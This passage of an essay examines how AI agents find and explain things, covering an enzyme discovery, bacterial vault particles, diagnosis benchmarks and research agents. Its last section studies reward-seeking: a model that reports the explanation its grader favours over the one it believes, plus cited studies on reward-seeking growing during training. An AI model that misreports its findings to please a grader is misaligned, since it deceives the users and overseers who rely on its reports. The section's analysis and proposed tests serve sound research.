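*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a discovery that came from a side investigation. An agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme remarked that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before it filed a report. The usual software for such searches sorts sequences by features specified beforehand. The researchers point out that this software misses any anomaly outside those features. They wanted to know whether a language model would notice one, and in this case it did. The agent's brief told it that reverse transcriptases were important, but nobody had told it that a row of repeats needed explaining.

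The enzyme was already known. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) traces it to a genome that Abby Korn, Jason Gill and two co-authors published in 2021. The genome belongs to MarsHill, a virus from American pig farms that infects bacteria. The team had identified the enzyme and proposed an RNA that went with it, but had not described the repeats or the partner gene beside them.

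Anthropic then asked seven of its models to describe the system from the same sequences. When the prompt contained the DNA, the four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90 per cent of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one of them spotted the repeats only 32 per cent of the time. In 39 per cent of its attempts with the files, that model never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat. The same model could therefore notice the repeats or miss them depending on how it read the data.

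Yoon and colleagues also looked inside Claude Mythos 5, the model that ran the search, and attribute the behaviour to particular internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. The dispute over "apparent" abduction lacks this kind of internal evidence, but here it covers only the first step, how the model noticed the repeats, and not how it weighed competing explanations of them.

The proposed explanation is that the enzyme, the partner gene and the repeats form one system, in which a set of different RNAs directs the enzyme. An obvious rival explanation is that the repeats are leftover copies that do nothing. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin reports that in published data on a related virus, these made up as much as 8 per cent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Useless copies could still produce RNA,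 but such a large share makes the rival explanation less likely.

However, the team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs. The geneticist Aaron Engelhart told CNN that the results were very interesting but demonstrated neither gene editing nor a mechanism. His comments appear in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story from early October, when the system's function was still unknown. By then the hypothesis was worth pursuing, and there was good evidence that the three parts belong together. There was much less evidence that the system could edit genes, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company suspected it could.

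### Who found it

Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described the same system. He told CNN it was "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively for that research and had put drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems into his private account.

Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He said information about his research might have reached the model through its training, but thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic denied the first possibility, saying that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not read them, according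 to a New York Times story that also ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* concludes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

This dispute is itself a problem of inference to the best explanation. The two findings would match whether the model had learned from Mestre's drafts, experts had steered the search towards a promising place, or the agents had found the system by themselves, so the match alone can't decide between these explanations. Infobae reports that in the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers described similar arrays beside a different family of enzymes, which they had found with a model trained only on DNA. This makes independent discovery more plausible. The experiment with seven models also supports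 independent discovery, since capable models usually detect the repeats when given the DNA. But it doesn't show how likely an agent was to reach that stretch of DNA with 200,000 clusters to choose from.

How much people guided the search is less clear. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the lead author once worked for Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. He thinks AI is good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw "a real shift", because the system received a broad direction and had to judge for itself what was interesting.

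Both can be right because they describe different steps. Experts picked a family of enzymes where they had reason to expect discoveries, decided which reports to follow up and did the laboratory work. According to Yoon and colleagues' description of the session transcripts, the agent picked out the repeats and recognised that they were unusual. If that is accurate, the agent chose a particular fact to explain by interpreting the loose goal of finding interesting examples, without having to replace that goal.

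In November Anthropic reported a second result, about vaults, which are hollow, barrel-shaped particles discovered in rat cells in 1986. Human cells contain thousands of them, and nobody knows what they are for. Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026) presents the first three-dimensional structure of a vault from a prokaryote (a bacterium or other cell without a nucleus). Biologists had already seen genes in simple organisms that resembled the gene for the main vault protein. One explanation was that these organisms also make vaults, but a similar gene need not produce a similar particle.

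*Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, describes the next stage of the work. Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins, found candidates in 29 large groups of bacteria, four groups of archaea and some viruses that infect bacteria, and helped to choose 44 genes for testing. Researchers put these genes into *E. coli*. Fifteen produced protein that the researchers could purify, and seven of those fifteen formed particles that looked like vaults. Thomas's *Des chercheurs ont utilisé Claude pour cartographier une structure cellulaire en 3D* reports that a more exacting form of electron microscopy confirmed the shape of four. The successes are stronger evidence because any of the candidates could have failed, and most did. The experiments don't show whether the particles form in the organisms the genes came from.

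Claude also made mistakes that people had to correct. A laboratory procedure it suggested delayed the project by two weeks. At another stage, a missing step in the image processing produced a map of the particle mixed with its own mirror image. The spirals in proteins nearly always turn the same way, so this error can be detected in a sufficiently detailed map, and the team had to redo the processing. But Claude helped cut the time for purifying vaults from three days to 90 minutes. Peirce would have valued this saving, because quicker tests let an inquirer take up hypotheses that were previously not worth the trouble.

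Outside biologists again disagreed about the credit. In Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, found it hard to tell how much was due to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources. Edward Marcotte, an evolutionary biochemist at the University of Texas, was not surprised by the candidates and thought the experimental confirmation was the real advance. Mestre complained again, saying he had been using Claude to write software that modelled how such proteins assemble into bacterial and viral vaults. Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its own. A second overlap with the same person is more surprising than one, but it is less surprising if he and Anthropic's biologists are drawn to the same few problems.

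### Diagnosis with a bill attached

Doctors have to decide which evidence is worth its cost, but most medical benchmarks for AI present all the findings at once. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts from a short summary and has to ask for anything else. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case and reveals a finding only on request. Every visit and test adds to the total cost. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

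| Who made the diagnosis | Correct (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Practising doctors | 20 | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 79 | $7,850 |
| o3 with a simulated panel | 80 | $2,396 |
| o3 with the panel, set for accuracy | 85.5 | $7,184 |

The panel is software from Microsoft that makes one model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another picks the tests that would best distinguish them, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests and a fifth checks for errors. Compared with o3 alone, the panel cut diagnostic costs by about 70 per cent without losing accuracy. The designers set the goal and the question came from the case, so the panel's contribution was better judgement about what to ask next.

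The comparison with doctors is less impressive than it looks. The doctors could not search the web or consult reference books, as they would in practice. The journal also chooses unusual cases that somebody has solved. The cases included no healthy patients, so a system that always diagnosed a rare disease would not lose points for false alarms in healthy people. And when someone ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result, which is a weaker check than a real patient's test result.

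*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a language model that reviewed their decisions and warned them of possible errors. Independent doctors who rated the visits found that these clinicians made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

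In the Nairobi study, the clinician chose the question and made the diagnosis, and the model only raised objections. That is much less than performing abduction, but it may be where a second opinion helps most, since a person who has thought of one good explanation can easily stop looking. The raters judged visits from their records, so they could approve a sensible diagnosis even if the patient turned out to have something else. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and the accuracy figures in particular probably understate what current systems can do.

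### Research agents and the choice of questions

AI companies now hand much of their own research to agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

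Monitoring a training run for problems is fairly similar to monitoring a pump, so the higher figure is encouraging. But researchers chose all these tasks in advance, and an agent can finish many of them without explaining anything. The figures are good evidence that agents can do assigned work, but little evidence about whether they would have chosen the right tasks themselves.

The search for reverse transcriptases offers some evidence of that second ability. The agents had 3,564 scored families of partner genes and wrote only 19 reports, so they turned down almost all of them. One report led to a system that Feng Zhang, a pioneer of gene editing, called "genuinely intriguing". To judge how well the agents chose, we would need to know how the other 18 reports fared and what the agents passed over. One model spotted the repeats at a low rate when it worked through files, which suggests that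 agents could be missing many puzzles.

Finkelstein observed that such agents can rapidly pursue a very large number of unproductive paths. The whole search used 215.6 million tokens, or about 227,000 per session, which costs far less than weeks of a biologist's time. That makes it worth giving agents questions that no doctoral student should spend a year on.

The saving applies only to the agents' part of the work. People still have to read each report and test the promising ones in the laboratory, and Sudre said from experience that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge". If agents produced 1,900 reports instead of 19, people would have to be much choosier about which to test, or let the agents choose, so an agent's judgement of which questions deserve a person's time would matter more than its speed.

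### When the reward favours the wrong explanation

Church could test his solution mechanically, and Anthropic's biologists could look for particles under a microscope. When nobody checks an explanation, a system whose goal is approval has reason to offer whichever one its grader already likes.

Suppose a program reports why the pump stopped, and an insurance assessor approves or rejects the report. After the grinding noise, a worn bearing has a probability of 0.53 and a blocked inlet 0.30. There was a storm last night, so the assessor finds a blocked inlet easy to believe, and approves 80 per cent of reports that blame one but only 50 per cent of reports that blame the bearing. For a fraction c of reports, the assessor has the pump taken apart and approves only the true explanation. If P is the probability of an explanation and A is how often the assessor approves it unchecked, its expected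 approval is

(1 − c) × A + c × P

| Share of reports checked | Blame the bearing | Blame the inlet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Three quarters | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The program does better by blaming the inlet rather than the bearing unless the assessor checks more than 56 per cent of reports. If the penalty for failing a check is nine times the reward for an approval, that threshold falls to about 11 per cent.

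Throughout the example, the program correctly assigns the bearing a higher probability than the inlet but writes about the inlet anyway, so the fault lies in what it reports. Training could also distort the probabilities themselves. If a language model earns approval for thousands of reports about blocked inlets, it may come to overestimate how probable a blocked inlet is, and it will then test the inlet first even when it works alone. An owner reading only the report could not tell which of the two faults had occurred.

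In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), a study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and colleagues tested whether training makes models more inclined to please a grader. Graders usually reward what users want, so a model that serves its grader behaves like one that serves its users. To tell the two apart, the researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions did what the grader wanted more often.

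Comparing stages of a single run is a good contrast because it holds most other things constant, as Lipton's rule for contrasts requires. But the experiment covered only one run of one model, without the safety training that a released model would receive. It tested whose wishes a model follows when they conflict, not whether the later versions had become worse at identifying causes or would have misreported a cause to suit the grader.

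In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research give a theoretical reason to expect such behaviour to spread. Their mathematical framework for how traits become more common during reinforcement learning predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

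Suppose a model has 10,000 practice attempts, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind of task has at most 100 chances to earn a reward, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn one on any of the 10,000 attempts. If every attempt were at the same kind of task, both would have the same number of chances.

This prediction is compatible with the earlier finding that a variety of goals favours accurate perception and an accurate world model, because a system that seeks approval from many graders has to understand both its tasks and its graders. Variety could therefore make a system very good at finding the true explanation but less reliable at giving it to the person who asked. This is a guess, because the framework makes no prediction about explanations.

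An experiment based on Højmark and colleagues' design could test whether a model that reports the wrong explanation has found the right one. Researchers could teach a model that its grader likes reports of blocked inlets and that the pump's owner wants the real cause, then give it maintenance records that point to the bearing. They could compare the cause it reports with the part it chooses to inspect when inspections cost money. If the model blames the inlet but pays to inspect the bearing, it has probably found the right explanation and is withholding it.
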